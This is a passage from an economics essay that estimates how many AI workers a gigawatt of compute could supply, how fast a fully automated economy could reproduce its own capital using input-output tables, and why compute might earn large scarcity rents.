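Much of the disagreement comes from how the estimates treat nights and weekends. A system that runs all 168 hours of the week works as long as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. Trammell and Korinek count it as one researcher, and the blog post counts it as one employee, even though it assumes employees work 40 hours a week. Epoch AI's token estimate compares a 24-hour day of computing with an eight-hour human workday but leaves out weekends, while Li and Bye count every hour.

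The table corrects for this. It puts Li and Bye's projection on the same scale using 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300 chip, a rate from a 2026 benchmark, and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as in the eight-GPU server. On these assumptions, their projected supply comes to about 33 million chips, which would need 50 gigawatts.

| Estimate | Basis | Millions running at once, per gigawatt | Millions of full-time workers, per gigawatt |
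|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek | Brain, 16-bit numbers | 1 | 4 |
| Input-output model | Brain, 8-bit numbers | 2.5 | 11 |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's chips | Brain, realistic chip speed | 0.2 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's chips | Tokens | 5 | 20 |
| *How Many Digital Employees* | Tokens, by number of GPUs | 2 | 8 |
| Li and Bye, most capable models | Agents per chip | 0.7–3 | 3–14 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Guess | not given | 1 |

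Epoch AI's two figures are the most useful pair because they describe the same chips. The brain method gives about 100,000 workers, and the token method gives 7 million. Part of the gap again comes from differences in hours. The rest arises because the token estimate implies that GPT-5 does a person's work with about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, which is a twentieth of Carlsmith's central figure but still within his range.

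The token estimate does not show that GPT-5 is twenty times as efficient as a brain, because it covers only tasks that the model could already do, and those are probably the tasks for which it needs the least computation. Full automation would also require machines to do the remaining tasks, some of which GPT-5 could not do with any number of tokens. A few million workers per gigawatt is therefore a reasonable central guess for a system that could replace people entirely, but the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

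Even at 11 million workers per gigawatt, one of the higher estimates, the 10 gigawatts of chips in use at the start of 2026 would have supplied the labour of only 110 million workers, about 3 per cent of the world's workforce. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the compute available in 2025 could not have driven explosive growth even if AI had been able to replace workers completely.

### What changes the rate

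Better software and hardware make a given level of ability cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 per cent a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the whole fall came from needing less compute, the same gigawatt would supply 13 times as many workers of fixed ability every year. But some of it came from cheaper chips, and possibly from thinner profit margins, so the number of workers per gigawatt must have grown more slowly. Benchmark scores also don't directly measure the ability to do a job.

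Customers may not want workers of fixed ability either. Li and Bye's hardware could run 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro but only about 30 to 170 million with the most capable models, so choosing a more capable model makes the workforce 11 to 57 times smaller. The blog post on digital employees predicts that until about 2028 companies will use nearly all efficiency gains to make agents more reliable, which would leave the cost of each agent about the same.

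Longer tasks also need more compute. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real programming sessions to find how many agents a system can serve. The sessions run for up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 tokens of input. The chips have to keep that history available while an agent works. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*, long conversations fill the fast memory, so operators have to move part of the history to slower memory or disks. Memory as well as arithmetic therefore limits how many agents a chip can run.

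In the benchmark, a GB300 chip sustained 57.5 agents and an H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, sustained 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Per megawatt, the figures were 61,400 and 2,600. Some of the difference may come from tuning, since Nvidia configured the GB300 system itself while Artificial Analysis configured the H200. The power figures also leave out cooling, networking and ordinary processors, so a one-gigawatt data centre of GB300s would run fewer than the 61 million agents they imply.

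Those agents also can't be counted as one worker each. The benchmark's slowest service level requires 20 tokens a second, or 72,000 an hour. At that speed, an agent that used as many tokens as GPT-5 did in METR's tests would take 1.4 to 14 hours to do a task that takes a person one hour. Agents can run faster, at up to 180 tokens a second in the benchmark, but each chip then runs fewer of them.

Idle time also lowers the rate. The factor of 4.2 for nights and weekends applies only if there is work to do then. Writing software or searching the scientific literature can continue overnight, but answering customers' calls mostly cannot. If demand followed office hours in one time zone, most of that factor would disappear, and operators would still need spare capacity for the busiest hour. Selling to customers around the world, or saving less urgent work for the night, would recover some of it.

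### Training, research and serving users

AI companies use only some of their chips to do work for customers. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they usually devote 50 per cent to research, 10 per cent to development and 40 per cent to inference. Research means trying out new designs, data and settings, and development means training the models that a company will release. According to Patel, the largest training stage for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, although the company had far more power available. Coordinating chips at many sites in a single run is difficult.

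Other figures for the share of compute used for inference are similar or lower. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share at 44 per cent in 2025, and *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. Li and Bye conservatively assume that 20 per cent of the compute in their projection will serve paying users. OpenAI and Anthropic were each on course for more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At 11 million workers per gigawatt, a company with 5 gigawatts could supply 22 million workers if it used 40 per cent of its compute for inference, and 11 million if it used 20 per cent.

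Dylan Patel expects the share of compute used for inference to keep falling, which is an unusual view. As each megawatt of inference brings in more revenue, a company can pay for its research with less inference compute, and better models could bring larger profits later. Patel thinks the shift has begun, because Anthropic's compute kept growing each month while its monthly revenue gains levelled off. Price cuts or weaker demand could have produced the same pattern. Research compute also supplies some AI labour, since part of it runs agents that do the research, and the results can later raise the number of workers per chip.

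### How fast capacity is growing

Raw arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore also compares chips by their memory and the connections between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, on this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. At these rates, agent capacity doubled in about five and a half months and compute in about nine. Each unit of compute could thus run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6), mainly because newer chips suit the work better.

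Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly. Better-suited chips add the most capacity while they are replacing older ones. After that, growth depends more on how many chips manufacturers can add. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The labour supplied could also grow more slowly than the number of agents. If the average task needed twice as many tokens after a year, a 4.6-fold rise in capacity would complete only 2.3 times as many tasks.

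### Robots and physical work

Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because manufacturers build few of them and custom-engineer much of each one. Tesla is aiming for less than $20,000 for its Optimus robot once production reaches scale. A price below $100,000 seems plausible with mass production, and $30,000 is the central assumption in the input-output model.

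A robot that worked all 8,760 hours of the year would supply the hours of more than four full-time workers, worth about $260,000 at $30 an hour. At that rate, a $30,000 body would pay for itself in six weeks, excluding the robot's share of a data centre. With Carlsmith's central figure, each robot needs a thirtieth of an eight-GPU server while it is working, which adds about $14,000 and extends the payback to two months. The payback would take four months if the robot worked only half the time, or about 14 months if it worked continuously but the body cost $300,000.

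A robot's chips could also cost far more than its body. If a robot needed 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, its chips would cost about $1.4 million and the payback would take five and a half years, by which time the chips might need replacing. Control software for a narrow job should need much less computation than a whole brain, and a purpose-built machine often doesn't need a humanoid body either. A delivery company, for example, would do better to buy self-driving vans than robots to drive ordinary ones.

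A robot uses about one kilowatt to move, and its share of a server uses another 0.4. A gigawatt could therefore power about 700,000 robots, which would supply the hours of 3 million workers. On the same assumptions, a gigawatt used for office work would supply the hours of 11 million. Electricity is a small part of the cost in both cases. The two kinds of labour differ more in how quickly they can expand. A company with spare chips can put another AI model to work almost immediately. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that robots have to be built from physical components, so production would take time to catch up even if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work.

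## How fast could an automated economy copy its own machines?

Robots and chips are made in factories that need machines, steel, concrete and electricity from other industries. An automated economy can grow only as fast as this network of suppliers can reproduce itself. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate that speed, and government statistics on industry are detailed enough to apply his method to a real country.

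### A toy economy of machines and materials

Suppose an economy has 100 machines and needs no workers. In a year, one machine can make either 10 tonnes of materials or two new machines, and each new machine takes 5 tonnes of materials. A tenth of the machines wear out every year.

If 50 machines make materials, they supply 500 tonnes, exactly what the other 50 need to build 100 new machines. Ten old ones wear out, so the stock grows at a rate of 90 per cent a year. If new machines start work at once, the economy doubles about every nine months. Any other split gives slower growth. With 60 machines making materials, the 40 builders would finish only 80 machines and leave 200 tonnes unused. With 40 making materials, the builders would run out of materials after 80 machines.

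This rate of 90 per cent is the economy's *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which it can expand if it reinvests all its output. In an economy with many industries, the output of each product has to cover three uses:

x = Ux + Wx + gCx.

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ux is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and Wx is what they need to replace worn-out capital. Cx is all the capital in use, which grows at the rate g. For machines in the toy economy, the equation is 100 = 0 + 10 + g × 100, so g is 0.9. With hundreds of industries, a computer solves for g and x together. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, from matrix algebra, guarantees a single best mix of industries.

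### The calculation for American industry

Binder's 2026 series *The AI industrial explosion* applies this method to the United States. It assumes that robots and AI systems replace all workers but that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 production methods. The main data are input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from all the others. Other government statistics give the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. The capital totals about $34 trillion, including roads, water systems and public power plants.

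The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. That success is encouraging, but the new calculation is harder because it applies the tables to a very different mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today, and construction makes up almost 20 per cent.

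The result depends heavily on how many hours factories run. The series covers three levels of plant use: today's level, an "emergency" level at which plants run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance, and a theoretical maximum with no stops. Binder expects robot-run factories to operate between the last two levels. The table gives the continuous growth rate per year as the model adds one cost after another.

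| | Today's plant use | Emergency use | Nonstop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Firms pay for robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to build | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If nothing were consumed, an economy running its plants at emergency levels would double in 1.2 years, and one running them nonstop would double in nine months. Consumption lengthens these doubling times to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. At today's plant use, the economy would take three years to double.

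Results are similar for other rich countries. Using coarser tables with 45 industries, and assuming free labour and today's plant use, the series finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data are unreliable.

### Paying for robots and compute

The first cost is small because robots and data centres are a small part of what a fast-growing economy has to build. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent. Even if labour were free, the economy would have to build power stations, steelworks and machine shops.

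In the series, making robots and compute ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. This is a larger drop than mining and building delays cause together, although Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much. A tenfold error is easily possible because estimates of the compute that matches a human brain vary so widely. The true cost could also be lower, but that would raise growth little, since even free labour gives a rate of only 0.85.

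### Poorer ores and the end of cheap oil

Fast growth would force mining companies to use worse deposits, so each tonne of metal would take more equipment. Among the bulk metals, this problem is most serious for copper. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. Almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would require mining about as much again. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that a tonne of copper would then need 1.4 times as much mining capital as now, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size.

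Ore would by then contain about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are held within ordinary rock and no longer form grains that a mine can separate out, so extraction would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for many uses, since it is abundant and carries electricity well enough in somewhat thicker wires. Iron, which matters more for machinery, is in no danger of running short. For all minerals together, depletion over the first several doublings lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

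Oil is different because most of it is burned. Today's technology can recover about 1.5 trillion more barrels, and doubling the world's capital would take 700 billion to a trillion. A fivefold increase would need more oil than there is. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning them would harm the climate, so the economy would probably have to switch to electricity from other sources.

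The table above accounts for both problems by doubling the capital that mining requires, which gives 0.70. The series also models the switch to electricity directly. At the costs expected for 2030, a nuclear grid gives 0.50, and a solar grid with four hours of battery storage gives 0.45. Four hours of storage would not keep factories running through the night, so even 0.45 is optimistic. If building delays lower these rates in the same proportion as they lower 0.70, growth falls to about 0.4 and the doubling time rises to about 1.7 years, or three to four years with consumption. For an economy that avoided fossil fuels, these estimates are better than those in the table.

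### The cost of waiting

A delay in building machines reduces growth more when the economy would otherwise grow faster. In the toy economy, suppose each new machine takes half a year to install. The machines entering service today were produced by the smaller stock of half a year ago, so the growth rate must satisfy g = e<sup>−g/2</sup> − 0.1. This gives growth of 0.63 per year, compared with 0.9 without a delay. With a delay of a full year, growth would be 0.50.

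The series assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The average delay is about half the construction time, because the first materials sit on the site for the whole project and the last ones for almost no time. Six months therefore corresponds to a one-year project. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and most factories take one to two years, so one year is a reasonable assumption for an economy with robot crews working day and night. If the average delay for buildings were two years, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 before counting any other delay.

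### How much would people reinvest?

The last row of the table uses the same saving formula as Korinek and Suh. Its figures fit an impatience rate of 10 per cent a year and a value of 1.5 for the preference for steady consumption. For nonstop use, these values give (0.95 − 0.10) / 1.5 = 0.57. People would then reinvest a little over half of their net output.

People might reinvest more if countries or companies compete. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and one reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8 a year while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has more than twice the output of the second. But the production data don't show that anyone would save this much. If people reinvested only a fifth of net output, a growth rate of 0.59 a year would fall to 0.12, and the economy would double in about six years.

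### Starting from today's economy

The United States produces many consumer goods and services but few machine tools, so its mix of industries is not the one that would grow fastest. To see why this matters, suppose that the machines in the toy economy are specialised, and that 90 make materials while only ten build machines. The best plan is to build only machine-building machines until the two groups are equal, which takes about 13 months. The total stock of machines grows by 61 per cent in that time, compared with almost 170 per cent in a balanced economy.

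The second part of *The AI industrial explosion* makes this calculation for 71 American industries, on the condition that people's consumption does not fall. It measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. At today's rate of plant use, this output doubles after 4.3 years, again 1.9 years later, and a third time after another 1.5 years. The output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them at the start.

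At emergency use, the first doubling takes 2.4 years if new capital is ready immediately. A half-year delay and a saving rate of 50 per cent raise this to 4.3 years. With a one-year delay and a saving rate of 30 per cent, the doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 per cent doesn't speed up the doubling, because the machine-building industries are already expanding as fast as they can.

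Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most. Much of this capital is housing, which is useless for making machines, and people still need most of the rest. The number of robots also matters less than one might expect. After about four years at emergency use, the model has more than 20 million robots, which would work as many hours as more than 80 million full-time workers.

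Even a small start would eventually lead to fast growth. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13 per cent of national output into a separate automated sector every year, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve years. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth of the original share adds only seven years because the automated sector reinvests everything it produces.

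These times assume a planner who knows in advance which factories the economy will need. Real investors would build some of the wrong factories, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked. Growth could be faster if the economy had already shifted towards heavy industry before full automation arrived. The first doubling could plausibly take four to seven years if governments and investors both favour expansion, but it would take longer if they did not.

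### Better methods and better technology

Today's factories use production methods that make sense when workers are expensive. The third part of *The AI industrial explosion* estimates how fast the economy could grow without any new inventions if firms instead chose methods suited to cheap labour. Its central figure is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The best-supported saving comes from leaving out everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and truck cabs. Together with faster construction, this gives a rate of 0.88. Firms could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because for almost all of its working life it is a tiny part of the capital stock. This second saving is much less certain, because Claude,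 Anthropic's AI system, estimated how far engineers could take it for each type of equipment without measurements of such redesigns.

Older production methods could also speed up growth. American industry in 1947 used more workers and fewer machines for each unit of output, so with free labour it could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as industry can now. If an automated economy could use the best method from any of five different years for each of the 97 products that can be compared over time, and also made the other savings, its growth rate would reach about 1.7 to 1.8. The calculation leaves out the cost of poorer ores and fuels, which these methods might change.

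Delays in building machines reduce the benefit of all such improvements. If every machine in the toy economy became twice as productive, growth without delays would rise from 0.9 to 1.9. With a one-year delay, it would rise only from 0.50 to 0.80.

New technology could speed up growth further. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories using today's physical technology copy themselves about once a year. In the third, tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks. The essay bases the third stage on experience curves, which relate falling costs to cumulative production, and on comparisons with living things. Its estimate for the second stage agrees well with Binder's,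 which is somewhat reassuring because Binder starts from industry accounts instead of stages of technology.

Readers of the essay argued about whether solar panels limit how fast an automated economy could copy its machines, because a panel needs time to generate the energy used to make it. One replied that this need not take a year, since plants such as duckweed can double in a day or two. The fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion* explains that today's silicon panels take about a year, but much of their material is there to make them last for decades. A thin panel designed to last one year could recover the energy used to make it far sooner. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the whole system would take about ten days. Including the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in building them, such a system could double about every 16 days.

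That figure is a limit for energy production alone. The design depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make on a large scale, and robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels. A doubling time of weeks for the whole economy is therefore much more speculative than one of a year or two.

### Shortages that averages could hide

Several readers doubted that production of the most advanced chips could keep up with such growth. Chip production is complex and involves long waits for equipment, so spending much more money might not speed it up enough. One reader suggested that the shortage might appear only after the economy's fourth doubling.

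Binder, replying under the name djbinder, argued that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Producers could make up for long delays by expanding earlier. If a chip factory takes three years to build and equip, an economy growing at 0.59 a year would have to start building factories now for almost six times its present demand for chips. It could probably do so if chips take up only a small part of its capital.

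On this argument, an economy could pay for the chips, but suppliers might still be unable to build the factories. Some of the equipment comes from very few firms, whose skills took decades to develop. If AI systems learned those skills quickly, more spending could produce more equipment. If they did not, a chip shortage could hold back the whole economy even though chips are a small share of spending, because the robots could not run without them.

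Binder also acknowledged that a chip shortage could be hidden inside a larger industry in the data. This is a real weakness, because the tables list 398 industries but the capital figures cover only about 70, so each detailed industry gets the average of its larger group. A chip factory therefore appears to need no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics manufacturer, although it probably needs far more. The model also leaves out foreign trade, so it treats imported components as though American factories made them with American methods.

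Averages can also make growth look too slow. The estimated rate for the United States is 0.54 using tables of 45 industries but 0.61 using tables of 398, because with finer categories the economy can concentrate on the products it needs most. More detail may therefore not lower the estimate. Finding a shortage of one component, though, would require studying that component, its suppliers and their delays directly.

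People may also remain necessary for a few tasks. Binder argues that if machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, workers from those 19 could move to the last one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that growth would take about five years, which would leave some time to automate the last task. But the workers would have to be able to do it. A lorry driver could probably learn to load trucks for a robot fleet within weeks, but learning to adjust the optics of a chip-making machine might take longer than the five years.

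### Who would buy the output?

In an economy that doubled every month, factories would for a while sell mainly to other factories. Most output in the fastest-growing economy consists of machines, metals and buildings for further production, so growth doesn't depend on people buying twice as many cars. But investors would have no reason to build them unless somebody wanted what the factories would eventually produce.

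Consumers could absorb far more than today's output. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, according to Binder. An economy that doubled every 2.2 years would reach ten times its starting size in about seven years. After that, people might want larger houses or round-the-clock personal care, and governments might want weapons. Other readers pointed out that an arms race has no natural upper limit. Consumer demand also depends on whether ordinary people receive enough of the income to buy anything, which the production tables do not measure.

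The input-output model therefore gives an upper limit on growth rather than a forecast. Vasco Grilo made this point when reposting *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder. He thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. Even with full automation, growth could be slow if governments restricted the factories or people chose to consume most of what the machines produced, so *The AI industrial explosion* goes too far when it treats any prediction of slow growth as a prediction that full automation will not happen. Shortages of ore and slow construction, however, would not be enough to keep growth near today's rate.

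### Looking for self-replication in current data

Trammell and Korinek measure self-replication by a rise in the share of spending on machines that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. There was little sign of such a rise as of July 2026.

Measuring labour's share of a machine's price requires counting wages along the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot sells for $100, of which the manufacturer pays $10 in wages, keeps $30 and spends $60 on parts. Workers get only a quarter of the value added by the manufacturer. But if half of the money spent on parts eventually becomes wages at suppliers, that adds $30, and workers get $40 of the $100. A complete count would also include the wages of people who made the machines that wear out in the process.

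The measure could also rise without any further automation. If higher demand doubled the price of the $100 robot while wages stayed at $40, the owners' share would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. This could easily happen with chips, whose prices can rise far above the cost of making them. Statisticians could avoid the problem by also counting the hours of human work that go into each machine, which do not change when a seller raises the price.

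## Why would the scarcest input become so expensive?

As long as buyers want more chips than factories can deliver, a chip can rent for far more than it costs to build and run. The difference depends on what the chip's work is worth to users and how quickly new chips arrive.

### From marginal product to scarcity rent

Suppose an insurer can use an hour on a chip to do claims processing worth $8. It will pay up to $8 for the hour, which is the chip's marginal product in that use. Other firms have uses worth $20, $5 or $1 an hour. If there are too few chips for everyone, the firms with the most valuable uses outbid the rest, and the price settles at the value of the least valuable use that still gets a chip. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that a cloud company should rent out any of its own chips whose internal use is worth less than the market price.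 The price therefore also equals the value of the least valuable hour the company keeps for itself.

Suppose owning and running a chip costs $1 an hour, including a normal return on the money invested in it. This is the chip's *reproduction cost*. If the chip rents for $5 an hour, the other $4 is *scarcity rent*, which owners earn only because supply cannot expand quickly. This gives investors a reason to build more chips. The new chips go to less and less valuable uses, and the rental price falls until it reaches $1 and the scarcity rent disappears.

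Competition can bring the price down only as fast as new chips arrive. Suppose firms would rent four times as many chips as exist at $1 an hour. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and demand stays the same, the shortage ends after a year and a half. If demand at that price instead triples every year, the ratio of demand to supply rises by a fifth each year. Supply can also respond late. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that investors hesitate because returns are uncertain, and Dylan Patel said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that news of a shortage takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain.

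### Two inputs that need each other

The price of a scarce input can rise even if nothing about that input changes. Let C be the amount of compute in an economy and M the number of machines it controls, such as robots, and let output be

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/M).

The elasticity of substitution is one half, so the two inputs are gross complements. The marginal product of compute is 0.5 × (Y/C)<sup>2</sup>, and the marginal product of machines is 0.5 × (Y/M)<sup>2</sup>. In the table, C stays at 1 while factories build more machines.

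| Machines | Output | Price of a unit of compute | Price of a machine | Compute's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.017 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.0002 | 99% |

With ten machines instead of one, output rises by 82 per cent and the price of compute more than triples. Compute then costs 100 times as much as a machine. Machine owners have ten times as many machines to rent out but earn, in total, a third of what they earned before.

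A unit of compute can't cost more than 2 units of output, because that is the most it could produce even if machines were free and unlimited. But its price relative to machines is (M/C)<sup>2</sup>, which can rise without limit. A prediction that compute will become 10,000 times as expensive as robots may therefore be mostly a prediction about how cheap robots will be.

Suppose a unit of compute costs 0.6 to reproduce for each period of use. At the start it earns only 0.5, so nobody builds more. With ten machines it earns 1.65, and the 1.05 above its reproduction cost is scarcity rent. Investors then have a reason to add compute until there are about 8.3 units, when its price falls to 0.6. The high price is brief if they can add compute within a year, but if each unit takes many years, compute's owners receive most of the economy's income for most of that time.

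If the inputs are instead gross substitutes, with an elasticity of two and the same weights, increasing the number of machines from one to ten raises the price of compute from 0.5 to 1.04 but cuts its share of income from 50 to 24 per cent. The price has no ceiling in this case, because output can grow without limit while compute stays the same. A scarce input can therefore have a high price without a high share of income, and it gets both only when the inputs are complements.

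### A constant price and nearly all the income

These examples require somebody to hold compute fixed. Restrepo instead lets compute grow without limit and asks what happens to its price. The answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of work. *Bottleneck* work must expand if output is to grow for ever, or else its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and national security as examples. *Supplementary* work does not need to expand for output to grow for ever, and its value stays within bounds. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics.

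If software can do every task with some finite amount of compute, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. A bottleneck left entirely to people would become more and more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth using compute there too. When all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute that would be needed to replace its workers, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Workers and compute no longer multiply each other's productivity, as they did in a Cobb–Douglas economy. They simply add up.

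Suppose each unit of output requires one unit of design and one of assembly. Only computers do design, and they use 2 units of compute for each unit. They can also do assembly, using 3 units of compute each time, and 20 people can each assemble one unit. If the economy has 30 units of compute, it uses all of them for design and produces 15 units of output. Five people have nothing to assemble, so two more units of compute would produce one more unit of output. The price of a unit of compute is therefore 0.5 units of output.

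Once compute passes 40 units, all 20 people are busy. Another unit of output then takes 5 units of compute, 2 for design and 3 for assembly, so the price of compute falls to 0.2 and stays there. With 100 units of compute, the economy produces 32 units of output, and compute earns 62.5 per cent of income. With 6,000 units, it produces 1,212, and compute earns 99 per cent. Its share rises because the amount of compute grows while the number of people stays the same.

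The price of compute can take a different path if software is the constraint. Suppose computers cannot yet do assembly. With 100 units of compute, the 20 people limit output to 20 and 60 units of compute sit idle, so an extra unit is worth nothing. Once software can do assembly, the price jumps from zero to 0.2. Restrepo finds the same pattern in the general model. The price declines smoothly to A if compute is the constraint throughout the transition, but if software is the constraint, the price can jump up each time software becomes able to do another task.

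In this model, the scarcity rent on an AI unit can disappear while its rental price stays the same. The AI unit described earlier costs $100,000, produces $60,000 a year after running costs and loses a fifth of its value annually. If lenders accept a 5 per cent return, its reproduction cost is $25,000 a year and its owner earns $35,000 in scarcity rent. But if anyone can build such units, and each new one still produces $60,000, no saver will accept 5 per cent for long. The normal return rises to 40 per cent, which raises the reproduction cost to $60,000 and eliminates the scarcity rent. High rental prices could therefore last much longer than any shortage of chips.

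Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so the model does not show how profitable it would be to build more. Restrepo also assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling. If further software improvements halved both compute requirements in the example, the price of a unit of compute would double to 0.4.

### What would a chip that did an engineer's job rent for?

Dwarkesh Patel estimated in July 2026 that if an AI system as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current pay for engineers, about 15 times the spot price (the price of renting a chip immediately, without a long contract). That multiple implies a spot price of about $1.90 an hour. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses $2.40 an hour, which comes to $21,000 a year and reduces the multiple to 12.

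The estimate is too low in one respect, because it treats a year of chip time as equal to a year of an engineer's job. If the chip also ran through nights and weekends, and firms had useful work for it then, it would do $1.1 million of work a year, 52 times what it costs to rent at $2.40 an hour.

This estimate may be too high if an AI engineer needs more than one chip. At $2.40 per chip-hour, the engineer's labour would still be worth more than the chips cost if it needed fewer than 12 of them while working office hours, or fewer than 52 while working around the clock. Most estimates are well below these limits. At the upper end of Carlsmith's range for the brain, however, one engineer would need 100 chips, and each chip would be worth only $11,000 a year even if it ran around the clock.

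Some readers of Dwarkesh Patel's post objected that the figure measures value, not price. One argued that competition between AI companies should push the rental price down towards the cost of the next-best alternative. This is right for the price of engineering work but not necessarily for chips. AI companies lower the price of the work by competing to sell it, but they also bid against each other for chips, which raises the rental price. If the number of chips cannot grow, most of what is left after competition lowers the price of the work goes to whoever owns the chips or the best model.

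### The value of the ten-millionth engineer

A more serious problem is that the calculation uses today's pay. Firms pay $250,000 for an engineer because engineers are scarce, so part of that salary is a scarcity rent. In the *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* interview, Dwarkesh Patel valued his million workers per gigawatt at $100,000 each, or $100 billion a year. Dylan Patel put the usual cost of compute at $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt, and answered that a million new software engineers would also lower engineers' pay.

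One reader guessed that the $250,000 could fall to $50,000 once AI systems had taken over programming. That would still be more than twice the spot price. The reader also thought the reasoning works best for software, because an AI system that designs drugs faster still has to wait for trials in patients.

The fall in value can extend beyond one occupation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) assumes that AI workers are perfect substitutes for people and that both work with ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment. Adding AI workers then lowers the value of all labour, including the rental price of the AI workers themselves. If ordinary capital has a weight of one third and its quantity is fixed, a tenfold increase in total labour cuts the price of labour by 54 per cent.

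Dwarkesh Patel argues that such worries resemble the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Skilled immigrants do not generally lower wages in the long run, because they specialise, start firms and have ideas that create new work. Investors also buy equipment for them to use. In the example with ordinary capital, the 54 per cent fall in wages disappears once there is ten times as much equipment.

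The readers' objection that AI workers, unlike immigrants, do not buy anything is weak, because the owners of AI workers receive the income and can spend or invest it. Ide and Talamàs give a better reason for doubt, which is that companies can run the same AI model on every available chip, whereas a large group of immigrants has varied knowledge. Millions of identical workers compete with one another more directly than millions of different ones.

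Timing also weakens the lump-of-labour reply. Economies take years to create new work for extra workers, because firms have to reorganise and build equipment, and chip factories can expand in that time. In the short run there may be too little new work to keep the value of AI engineers at $250,000, and in the long run there may be enough chips to bring the price of chips down to cost. That price can stay near $250,000 only if demand adjusts quickly and supply adjusts slowly.

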